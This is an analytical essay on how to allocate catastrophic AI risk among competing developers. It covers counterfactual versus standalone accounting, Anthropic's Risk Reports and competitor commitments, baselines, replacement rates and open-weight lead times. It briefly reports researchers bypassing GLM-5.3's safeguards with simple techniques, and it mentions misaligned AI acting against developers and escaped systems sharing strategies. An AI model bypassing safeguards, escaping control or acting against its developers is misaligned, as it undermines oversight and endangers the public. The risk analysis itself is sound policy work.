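The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the added-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

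A company that followed this procedure in the three-developer example would tell the public that the risk is 3% and that stopping alone would not reduce it. Reporting both is more informative than reporting either alone, and the extra work discourages the company from using the argument casually.

The procedure has gaps, though. An argument that plays a minor part in the decision requires the four analyses but not the special approval. Anthropic decides whether the part is major or minor. It also decides whether the industry-wide risk is "high", which the policy does not define with a figure. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle.

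Relying on the added-risk argument doesn't automatically trigger external review either. The policy requires it only when a report covers "highly capable" models and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The trust can request a review in other cases. A comparison with competitors is likely to contain commercial secrets, which Anthropic may redact, so outsiders would find this part of the report especially hard to check.

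### Three commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic also makes three promises about how it will act in particular competitive situations. Two concern highly capable models, which it defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
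| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying as needed |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

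Because of the word "every" in the second situation, neither of the first two commitments applies if one rival has excellent safeguards and another has none. The least careful competitor therefore determines whether Anthropic has promised to hold back. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and under its policy it would strongly consider doing so, but it has not promised to.

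In the three-developer example, the first two commitments apply only where a developer using counterfactual accounting would already hold back. If no rival has a comparable model, or every rival has a guarded one, an unguarded release raises the risk from zero to 3%, so the gross and counterfactual charges are the same. The two charges differ once a rival has released an unguarded model, but the commitments then require no delay.

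The commitments can even be less strict than added-risk accounting, because they apply only when a developer has strong evidence that its rivals will be careful. Suppose there is a 50% chance that at least one rival will release an unguarded model. The expected added risk of a developer's own unguarded release is then 1.5%, which exceeds the whole budget. But a developer that puts the chance at 50% doesn't have strong evidence that its rivals will be careful, so it hasn't promised to delay. Anthropic requires this evidence because it often won't know enough to tell which situation it is in. It hopes that companies that can show they are careful will help one another avoid a race to the bottom.

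The first two commitments became more relevant in November 2026. Zinner reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the overall course of the company's research.

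The effect on the commitments is less clear, since they depend on whether a particular model is highly capable. The first also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so a forecast could satisfy that half of the condition. Anthropic would still need clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. According to Zinner, the company was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

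### What the first two Risk Reports did

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under the new policy. For each threat, the company committed to addressing both "marginal" risk, with other developers' systems as the baseline, and "absolute" risk, which it defined unusually as the risk there would be across the industry if every AI developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

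This is neither the true total nor a standalone risk. It answers the question of what would happen if everyone behaved as this company does, and applying it to three of the earlier cases shows what it can detect:

| Case | Each developer's standalone risk | Risk if all were like that developer | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three interchangeable developers | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Three independent risks of 1% | 1% | 2.97% | 2.97% |
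| Two complements | 0% | 0% | 3% |

In the first two cases, the figure equals the true total because the developers are alike. The figure also reveals an overrun that a regulator would miss by only comparing each developer's standalone risk with the budget. For example, three developers with independent risks of 0.9% would each report about 2.7% under Anthropic's definition and exceed the budget.

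The figure remains useful when developers differ. With three independent developers and a budget of 1%, a developer passes the test if its risk is no more than about a third of a percent, so the total stays within budget if all three pass. The same is true if attackers always use the most dangerous model. The test can be too strict, since a developer with a 0.9% risk fails even if its two rivals are harmless and the total is within budget. It also misses complements. An industry in which every model could design a pathogen and none could run a laboratory would pose no risk, but the real industry contains some models that can do the first and others that can do the second.

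In its February summary, Anthropic rated these risks in words, not numbers. It rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risks from sabotage by AI systems and from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. It gave each threat one overall rating instead of rating absolute and marginal risk separately. Anthropic concluded that continuing to develop and deploy its models passed a societal cost-benefit test. Since it judged the risks low, it didn't need to argue that a high risk was tolerable because competitors would create it anyway.

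The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and described the company's position on 15 July. It again covered both absolute and marginal risk, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents in raising its rating for the danger from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Thezvi would have leaned towards "medium", and noted that the three ratings seem to have no strict definitions. Without definitions, nobody can compare the ratings with a budget of 1%, or say how much of it the August increase used.

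The trust had not requested an external review of the August report, and thezvi thought it should next time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did review one part with access to a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. Anthropic therefore appears not to have needed the added-risk argument in either report, and its special procedure for using that argument is still untested.

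### Baselines that no rival can move

Another way to combine the two approaches is to measure added risk from a fixed baseline. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts static standards, which stay the same whatever is on the market, with marginal ones, which depend on what is already available. Under a static standard, a rival's reckless release doesn't make anyone else's model look safer.

Anthropic's 2023 baseline works this way. A model crosses the company's threshold if it lets a well-funded team develop, from start to finish, a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, when the team would "otherwise" have had to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote gives the world of 2023 models as an example of what "otherwise" means. Under that baseline, an Anthropic model that can replace those specialists crosses the threshold even if a competitor has already released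 one that can.

The 2023 date appears only in this definition of what a model can do. Anthropic also recommends that developers of such models show that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe through them, but doesn't specify a baseline for that comparison. A company could therefore use 2023 to decide whether its model is dangerous and today's market to decide whether its safeguards are good enough.

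The main advantage of a fixed baseline for a risk budget is that it subtracts a fixed amount. Suppose the budget is 1% a year, and the yearly risk with only the models of 2023 would be 0.2%. The regulator can set aside 0.2 percentage points once, which leaves 0.8 points for all the models developers have released since. With a rival baseline, the amount subtracted grows with every dangerous release.

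However, a fixed baseline does not make the charges add up to the total increase in risk. If no unguarded model existed in 2023, each of the three interchangeable developers, measured alone against that year, raises the risk from zero to 3%. Each is charged 3%, as with standalone risk, and the charges sum to 9%. The regulator has to measure all the developers together against 2023 to find the real increase, which is 3 percentage points.

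Analysts can also start from a world without AI. They divide an attack into steps, estimate how likely each step is to succeed, and revise those estimates to allow for AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups a year try to make a biological weapon. Each has a 5% chance of finding a workable design, then a 10% chance of producing it, then a 10% chance of releasing it effectively. The yearly risk is about 0.1%. If AI doubles the chance of finding a design and quadruples the chance of producing it, the risk rises to about 0.8%. The increase of 0.7 percentage points comes from the AI industry as a whole, so the regulator still needs a rule for dividing it among developers.

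This method shows which step matters most, and testers can study some steps separately. But the baseline becomes harder to observe as it ages. To measure what a new model adds to the tools of 2023, an experimenter would ideally give a control group the models of that year, which is difficult once companies have withdrawn them. Defences also change. Better vaccines may make a society safer than it was in 2023 despite more capable models, and the analyst has to decide whether the imagined world with only 2023 models has those vaccines.

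A company's rivals can't change its fixed baseline, but the company can. In the February 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic measured automated research against AI progress between 2018 and 2024. The July version drops the dates and uses two baselines instead. Progress has to be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the best sustained pace it has observed without such help.

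The threshold is harder to reach when progress must be faster than two baselines, the current rate without AI's help and the past rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI capabilities once improved by 10 points a year without AI's help, that they would now improve by only 4 without it, and that AI keeps the rate at 10. Progress is then two and a half times as fast as it would be without AI but no faster than before, so the threshold isn't met. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and that a steady trend gives some reason to expect the trend to continue. Someone measuring AI's contribution to progress would use only the first baseline and conclude that AI contributes more than half.

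People can also disagree about the measurement even when the baseline is clear. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's own figures. METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. When an estimate is that close to the threshold, small choices about data decide whether the company is judged to have crossed it.

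### Comparing only with a model that has passed

A European transport rule requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. A safer railway can raise the standard for the next one, but a dangerous railway doesn't lower it. Similarly, under Anthropic's third commitment, a competitor's better safeguard can raise what the company expects of itself, but a worse one has no effect.

The rule is reasonable for railways because regulators have already accepted the existing systems. Without that condition, it could allow a dangerous AI model merely because an equally dangerous one is on the market. For AI, the rule also needs to require that the reference model itself has passed.

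The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, includes a requirement of this kind. A company can avoid some duties, such as arranging an independent external evaluation, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. In general, the reference model must have passed the code's risk assessment, and the company must know enough about it to compare the two. The new model must not introduce materially different dangers or score higher on relevant capability tests.

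In the three-developer example, this rule blocks the excuse from the outset. The first unguarded model poses a 3% risk and fails, so neither the second developer nor the third can use it as a reference. By contrast, OpenAI's clause on rivals lets the company consider relaxing its safeguards when a rival releases a model without comparable ones. Anthropic's second commitment is closer to the European rule, because it uses competitors as a standard only if they can argue strongly that they have contained the risk.

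A company needs to know the reference model well, and it usually has much less information about a competitor's models than about its own earlier ones. It will therefore mostly compare a new model with its own last one, and small increases in risk can accumulate. If "similarly safe" allowed each model to be 5% riskier than its predecessor, the risk would double in about fifteen generations. Comparing every model with the original reference would prevent this.

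Even a perfect reference rule limits the risk of each model but not the total risk. If the reference model has a yearly risk of 0.9%, two equally safe models from competitors could also pass. If the three fail independently, the total is again about 2.7%. To limit the total, a regulator would have to lower the acceptable risk per model as the number of models grew.

### A weighted average

The remaining possibility is to combine standalone risk and the counterfactual charge in a single number. Let w be the weight on standalone risk, between 0 and 1:

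charge = w × standalone risk + (1 − w) × counterfactual charge

In the three-developer example, a weight of one third produces a charge of 1% for each developer. No dangerous developer is charged zero, and the charges add up to the true total of 3%.

The difficulty is that the right weight depends on how the developers' risks interact. If A is the sum of the standalone risks, C is the sum of the counterfactual charges and T is the true total, the charges add up to T only when

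w = (T − C) / (A − C)

| Case | A | C | T | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three interchangeable developers | 9% | 0% | 3% | 1/3 |
| Two complements | 0% | 6% | 3% | 1/2 |
| Three complements, all needed | 0% | 9% | 3% | 2/3 |
| Three developers, 80% each | 216% | 8.64% | 89.28% | 7/18 |

With two developers, the required weight is always one half, unless their risks don't interact, in which case any weight works. With more developers, it varies widely. If the developers are interchangeable, the weight is one divided by their number, so ten developers need a weight of one tenth. If they are complements that are all needed together, the weight approaches one as their number grows.

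Using the wrong weight can lead a regulator to miss an excessive risk or to order unnecessary cuts. Suppose a regulator fixes the weight at one third because there are three interchangeable developers, and two of them then merge. The shared risk is 1.2%, which is over budget. Each of the two remaining companies has a standalone risk of 1.2% and a counterfactual charge of zero, so each is charged 0.4%. The charges add up to 0.8%, and the regulator wrongly concludes that the risk is within budget. With three developers and a weight of one half, a shared risk of 0.7% would produce charges totalling 1.05%, and the regulator would order cuts that the budget did not require.

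The regulator could recalculate the weight every year, but it would need to know the total risk, T, first, because the formula contains it. The charges would only divide a total that the regulator had already estimated, so it couldn't use them to check whether that total was within budget.

Sometimes no weighted average of the standalone risk and the counterfactual charge gives the correct total. Suppose three developers share a 1% risk of misuse that any one of their models is enough to create, and there is a separate 1% risk of an accident that can happen only if all three systems are running. The true total is 2%. Each developer alone poses a risk of 1%, and removing any one of them lowers the total from 2% to 1%, so its counterfactual charge is also 1%. Every weighted average of the two is therefore 1%, and the three charges add up to 3%. The Shapley value gives the correct total because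 it also counts what a developer adds when it arrives second, which here is nothing. Each developer's charge is then the average of 1%, 0% and 1%, or about 0.67%.

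## How far one developer's risk replaces another's

Supporters of counterfactual and gross accounting disagree partly about what attackers do when one developer tightens its safeguards. If they move to another model, the safeguards barely reduce the overall risk, and a counterfactual charge near zero is accurate. If many give up, or do worse with the other model, the developer had been adding real risk. The three-developer example assumes that every attacker moves immediately and loses nothing by moving.

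The disagreement can be expressed as a replacement rate, r. This is the fraction of the risk passing through one developer's systems that would arise through other systems if that developer were absent:

r = 1 − (counterfactual charge ÷ path share)

In the three-developer example, with attackers spread evenly, each developer has a path share of 1% and a counterfactual charge of zero, so r is 1. With three independent risks of 1%, each developer has a path share of 0.99% and a counterfactual charge of 0.98%, so r is about 0.01. The rate can also be negative, as in the earlier example of a pathogen-designing model and a laboratory model. There, an equal split gives each developer a path share of 1.5%, but each counterfactual charge is 3%, so r is −1.

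### When attackers would switch

Williams and colleagues set out three conditions for total misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to the level of an equally capable rival's. They don't claim the list is complete.

| Condition | What it requires | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Bad actors know about the rival's risky model | Questionable |
| Low switching costs | They can move to it with little trouble | Questionable |
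| No complementarities | Using both models gives them no advantage over using one | Unlikely |

Attackers may use a famous model because they have never heard of a more dangerous one. If the famous model's developer weakens its safeguards, some attackers who would have failed will succeed, even though a riskier model was already available.

Would-be hackers can now learn from the news which model to download, so their awareness has probably improved since Williams and colleagues wrote in October 2025. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, described an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can turn a software flaw into a working attack on its own. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu AI, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already ranked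 GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Williams and colleagues think switching costs are probably low in most cases, though moving from a hosted service to an open model can require computing power and technical skill. Neither price nor safeguards are much of an obstacle. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, a simulated network attack of fixed length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

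But attackers don't necessarily do everything they could. The AI commentator Nathan Lambert observed that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (cited in Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Yet the model can write exploits. It built working ones in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, the closed model whose hacking ability led Anthropic to restrict access to it. Attackers may be slow to switch to GLM-5.3, investigators may be slow to identify the model behind an attack, or few people may want to launch one. Only slow switching would imply a low replacement rate.

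The condition about complementarities is the least likely to hold. An attacker could use a guarded but very capable model to solve the innocent-looking parts of a problem and an unguarded model to solve the rest. Weakening the capable model's safeguards would then help the attacker even if the unguarded model stayed available.

A developer's counterfactual charge can remain substantial if some attackers don't know of an alternative model or can't switch to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the 3% risk passes through one developer's model, so its path share is 1.5%. If the developer withdraws the model, 80% of the attackers who used it know of an equally dangerous alternative, and 90% of those manage to switch. The replacement rate is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the developer's counterfactual charge is the remaining 28% of 1.5%, or 0.42%.

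### Accidents and loss of control

Attackers look for a model without safeguards, so tightening one model sends them to another. Ordinary users have no such reason to switch and mostly stay where they are. Williams and colleagues therefore expect accident risks, such as bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and harm to users' mental health, to grow with the number of people exposed. When a company weakens its safeguards, its own users face the danger whatever happens to a rival's users. None of these harms counts as a catastrophe under the risk budget, but the risk from a defect in AI agents that run hospitals or power grids could also grow with use.

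A company's counterfactual charge can be zero even when repairing a defect in its AI would reduce the risk, because the charge is based on removing the company, not the defect. Suppose two companies have the same defect and equally many users, and each company's users account for a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe. If one company disappeared and all its users moved to the other, the total risk would still be about 2%, so its counterfactual charge is zero. If it repaired the defect and kept its users, the total would fall to about 1%. A regulator deciding whether to require the repair needs to compare the risk with and without the defect.

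Loss of control differs even more from the three-developer example, because each additional system that could escape is another chance of failure. Williams and colleagues add that escaped systems might amplify one another's harmful behaviour, or exchange code and strategies and become harder to control. In that case the replacement rate could be negative.

A flaw that several developers share can raise r. In the earlier example where 80% of each developer's 1% risk came from a common flaw, r is 0.57. A risk so large that several developers would probably cause the same catastrophe can also raise r. In the earlier example where each developer had an 80% chance of building a lethal AI, r is about 0.9. For small and separate risks, which a 1% budget would ideally leave, r is close to zero.

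### How long a lead lasts

Rivals also need time to catch up. Suppose one of the three developers releases its unguarded model seven months before the other two. During those months the 3% yearly risk exists only because of that release, so the leader adds

3% × 7/12 = 1.75%

The first model adds no risk for the rest of the year, since the other two would have created the same risk without it. Its counterfactual charge for the year is 1.75%, which alone exceeds the 1% budget. A four-month lead would use the budget exactly. The latecomers' charges are still zero, so the three charges sum to 1.75%, while the true total risk is 3%.

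A company that stays ahead of its rivals keeps adding risk. Suppose the yearly risk from the most capable unguarded model grows by 1.2 percentage points each year as models improve. If one company's unguarded models are always seven months ahead of its rivals', the yearly risk stays about 0.7 points higher than it would be without that company.

The companies' clauses on rivals also differ in how much lead time they allow. OpenAI has to wait until a competitor has acted, which leaves little or no lead if the competitor's model is equally capable. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed it to act on a forecast. Even if the forecast was exactly right, an unguarded release two months before the competitor's would have added 3% × 2/12, or 0.5%, to the risk.

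For misuse, the lead ends only when an equally capable model without effective safeguards becomes available, because a rival that has them doesn't pose the same danger. Open-weight models are the natural comparison because, as AISI explains, anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models vary with what analysts measure. For each major open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index to when the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level. Fable 5.1's lead ended with that release, so it lasted 64 days. By 3 December the best open score was 93 days behind, because no better open model had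 appeared. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind on release.

The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. Gaps in hacking tend to be longer. AISI measured four months on narrow tasks and almost seven on simulated network attacks, though it considers the simulations weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It had found a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 where the best closed models were six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's list of estimates, *Open-weight models*, also includes a gap of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

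*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trail the frontier by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train their models for tests they can see, which plausibly explains the difference. If so, public scores make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

For several of these gaps, the table shows the risk a leader would add in the first year if the danger were 3% a year and the leader's model had no safeguards.

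| Measure | Lead | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | 64 days | 0.53% |
| General index, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months | 1.00% |
| Hacking, July 2026 (AISI) | 4–7 months | 1.00–1.75% |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 months | 1.50–1.75% |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months | 2.00–2.50% |

The choice of measure therefore decides whether the leader stays within a 1% budget. A general index can be a poor guide to a particular danger. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index when it came out. But in government tests reported by the news site TechInformed, it did not run code of its choice in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the most cyber-capable comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. A regulator worried about biological weapons would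 need yet another estimate, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results.

Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. This doesn't affect misuse by customers, who can't use a model before its release. But the danger of loss of control starts when the model exists, and a rival's model adds to that danger instead of replacing it.

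A lead can also reduce risk if the leader uses it well. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models were widely available. Suppose a leader restricts its model so well that it adds no risk for seven months, and the repairs made in that time cut the yearly risk from rivals' later models from 3% to 2.4%. Over the remaining five months, the leader lowers total risk by 0.6 × 5/12 = 0.25 percentage points, so its counterfactual charge is −0.25%. This benefit counts even if rivals' conduct is held fixed, because it comes from better-defended software.

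### Moonshot's filtered model

A rival's safeguards can change the baseline too. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed its model getting better at hacking as training continued, though nobody had set out to teach it this. The company traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error. It removed both from the version it planned to publish. Its aim, quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

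Moonshot tested the effect by asking the model to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The published version solved 81% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores on the same test of 33.3% for Kimi K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model. The cuts do not seem to have ruined the model for ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score within a point of Claude Opus 5.5's on a test of coding agents.

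Without the cuts, Moonshot's Kimi would have been the best open model on this test, at 90.5%. With them, the best is still DeepSeek's, at 85.7%. The cuts therefore lowered the best open score by 4.8 points, about half of the 9.5 points they took off Kimi's own score. If another company now released an unguarded model that scored 95%, it would beat the best open model by 9.3 points, instead of the 4.5 points by which it would have beaten an unfiltered Kimi. Test points aren't probabilities of catastrophe, but they show the direction of the effect. When one developer becomes more careful, a reckless rival's counterfactual charge rises even though the rival's own conduct hasn't changed.

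Maier reports that Moonshot also compared K3.1 Pro with rivals' models, arguing that it remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is weak evidence that attackers could do the same harm without K3.1 Pro, because they may be unable to get past the closed models' safeguards. The comparison with DeepSeek's open model is more relevant, but it assumes that the filtering lasts. Someone with Kimi's weights could train it further on hacking material, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss to test its worst case.

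### Measuring replacement, and what a partial rate does

Benchmark scores can show that a substitute exists, but establishing a replacement rate near one requires evidence of how people use the models. It would be strong evidence if a developer withdrew a model, successful attacks across all models stayed level, and investigators found the same groups using other systems. Controlled trials could add support if volunteers attempting a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task did as well with a rival's model as with the developer's, and no better with both. The rival's model would also have to be available already, because otherwise the developer would still be adding risk until its release.

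Williams and colleagues warn that bias may lead companies to overrate their own safety measures and underrate their competitors', and that competitive pressure may make this worse. A company estimating the replacement rate for itself therefore has reason to be careful, because if it underrates a rival's safeguards, it will overestimate the rate and set its own charge too low.

Partial replacement can still hide an overrun. If every developer has the same rate and the path shares add up to the true total T, the counterfactual charges add up to (1 − r) × T. For three developers with equal path shares and a total of 3%:

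| Replacement rate | Each charge | Sum of charges | Against a 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 3.0% | Over |
| 0.5 | 0.50% | 1.5% | Over |
| 2/3 | 0.33% | 1.0% | At the limit |
| 0.9 | 0.10% | 0.3% | Within |
| 1 | 0.00% | 0.0% | Within |

Any rate above two-thirds makes a total risk of three times the budget look acceptable. A regulator who knew the rate could correct for it by dividing the sum of the charges by 1 − r. At a rate of 0.9, 0.3% ÷ 0.1 recovers the true 3%. But the result becomes very sensitive to errors in the rate as the rate approaches one. If the regulator put the rate at 0.95 instead of 0.9, the same charges would imply a total of 6%, and at 0.8, 1.5%. If the rate is exactly one, no correction can recover the total.

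## Baselines that every developer sets by pointing at the others

A counterfactual charge takes the rivals' conduct as given, which is reasonable when one developer is making one decision. But when every developer uses the same rule, each one's conduct becomes part of the others' baselines, and nothing outside the group determines those baselines.

### Two outcomes that both pass

Suppose all three developers in the standing example follow the same rule, which lets a developer have an unguarded model on the market only if that developer's counterfactual charge is at most 1%, the whole budget. Suppose also that safeguards are expensive enough that a developer drops them whenever the rule allows. The cost can be considerable. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds roughly 20%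 to the computing they need.

The charge for going unguarded depends on how many rivals have already done so:

| Unguarded rivals | Risk without this developer | Risk with it unguarded | Charge | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% | 3% | No |
| One | 3% | 3% | 0% | Yes |
| Two | 3% | 3% | 0% | Yes |

If all three developers start out guarded, each would be charged 3% for dropping its safeguards, so none does and the total risk stays at zero. If all three start out unguarded, each is charged 0%, so none has to change anything and the total risk stays at 3%. In both cases, every developer obeys the rule given what the other two are doing. So even if everyone applies the rule honestly and with perfect information, the total risk depends on where the developers started.

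Developers can move from the safe outcome to the dangerous one much more easily than they can move back. When only one developer has dropped its safeguards, its charge is 3%, so a regulator can order it to restore them. Once a second developer drops its safeguards, the regulator can no longer order either to restore them, because each now has a charge of 0%. If all three drop their safeguards and the first then restores its own, the other two still have charges of 0%, because each is charged on the basis that the other is unguarded. The rule requires the last developer to restore its safeguards only after the other two have done so voluntarily. In a field of ten, one developer dropping its safeguards allows the other nine to do the same, and nine must then restore theirs voluntarily before the rule requires the tenth to do so.

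In the discussion under *marginal risk is bs*, the online post with the careless virus laboratory, its author compares a similar situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag only if they all cooperate, and each is happy to cooperate as long as the others do. The comparison holds if the danger is large enough to deter a developer from going first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost a developer 1,000 units, so a 3% risk is an expected loss of 30, and that being the only unguarded developer would win it customers worth 10. Going first would leave it 20 worse off on average, so it needs only some assurance that the others will hold back too.

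If those customers were worth 40, going first would leave it 10 better off. Once all three had done it, the gains in customers would cancel out and each would be 30 worse off. That is a prisoner's dilemma. Assurance isn't enough, because each developer would gain by breaking a promise that the others kept.

### Releases that have happened and releases that developers expect

If developers may count the releases they expect from others in their baselines, the group can reach the dangerous outcome even when every developer follows the rule. If they may count only releases that have already happened, the group can reach that outcome only if at least one developer breaks the rule or never accepted it.

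Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warned about this before most of the companies had clauses on rivals. They propose that companies and regulators set limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. Where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, they would usually apply the limit to the increase AI causes. But they found it unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems, and whether it should include systems that competitors are expected to release. If it included those, they wrote, each company might behave recklessly partly because it reasons that its competitors will.

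Surprisingly little suspicion is needed. Suppose each of the three developers thinks that each rival has a probability q of releasing an unguarded model, independently of the other. The risk it expects to add by doing the same is

3% × (1 − q)²

This falls to 1% when q is about 42%. Three developers could each think that each rival will probably be careful, and still all pass the test, release unguarded models and create a 3% risk. With ten developers the exponent is nine, and a q of about 12% is enough. Every developer can then say that it was right to worry about reckless releases, so a good forecasting record is no evidence that the forecasts were harmless.

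Koessler and colleagues argue that setting risk thresholds in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But a company that is allowed to revise its forecast of what its rivals will do regains much of that freedom without changing the threshold. Such forecasts may be hard to exclude altogether, since Koessler and colleagues also expect companies to weigh strategic considerations alongside risk thresholds, such as whether a competitor is likely to release a similar model soon.

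Baselines built on actual releases have a different weakness, because developers can misjudge what their rivals have released. Williams and colleagues describe two such errors. A company may overestimate a rival's capabilities, for instance because the rival's announcements exaggerate them or rely on tests that aren't comparable. It may also underestimate the rival's safeguards. Either error gives the company a mistaken reason to weaken its own safeguards.

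A mistake of this kind can be self-fulfilling. If B wrongly concludes that A's model is unguarded and drops its own safeguards, C can then correctly observe that an unguarded model is on the market. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance each year of misjudging any particular rival in this way, and the errors are independent. Three developers make six such judgements, so there is a 26% chance that at least one is wrong. With ten developers, there are ninety judgements and the chance rises to 99%. Williams and colleagues note that companies have sometimes collaborated on evaluations, which could make these errors rarer.

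### How small allowances accumulate

Real safeguards vary in strength, and a developer that compares itself with rivals usually allows itself what it considers a small increase in risk. Suppose three developers all do this, each starting with a standalone risk of 1%. Attackers always use the most dangerous model, so the total risk equals that of the riskiest developer. The developers take turns setting their risk, and each may exceed its riskiest rival by 0.1 percentage points.

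A goes to 1.1%, B to 1.2%, C to 1.3%, and then A to 1.4%. After thirty turns, ten for each developer, A is at 3.8%, B at 3.9% and C at 4%. The total risk is four times the budget, although no step raised it by more than 0.1 percentage points. A regulator who then added up the counterfactual charges would get 0.1%, all of it from C.

Alaga and Chen analysed this problem in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025). A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. The developers in the drift example use a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Developers' policies are inconsistent about which kind they use, and Alaga and Chen worry that if companies moved towards post-AI baselines, each new model could look incrementally safe while the combined risk became unacceptable.

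Using a less dangerous rival for comparison helps less than one might expect:

| What each developer may do in its turn | Riskiest developer after thirty turns |
|---|---|
| Exceed the riskiest rival by 0.1 points | 4.0% |
| Exceed the average of its rivals by 0.1 points | 3.0% |
| Exceed the safest rival by 0.1 points | 2.5% |
| Match the riskiest rival | 1.0% |
| Exceed a fixed 1% by 0.1 points | 1.1% |

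Even the safest rival keeps getting riskier, because it also compares itself with the other developers. Risk stops rising only if developers are allowed no extra risk above their baseline, or if that baseline is something none of them can change.

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers specify which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Disclosure would make the drift visible, but preparing is harder because by the thirtieth turn no developer can lower the total much alone. If C withdrew completely, the total would fall only from 4% to 3.9%.

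The drift is faster when developers take turns more often or when there are more of them. If each takes a turn every three months, thirty turns take three developers two and a half years but ten developers only nine months. *marginal risk is bs* points out that a company can keep its marginal risk low at every stage by taking smaller steps more often, and that ten companies that each add 1% in a month add 10% between them. The post suggests that a limit on the rate of increase would make more sense than a limit on each step, though its author hadn't seen anybody propose one. A rate limit would slow the drift but not stop it. If each of the three developers could take only one turn a year, they would still reach 4% in ten years.

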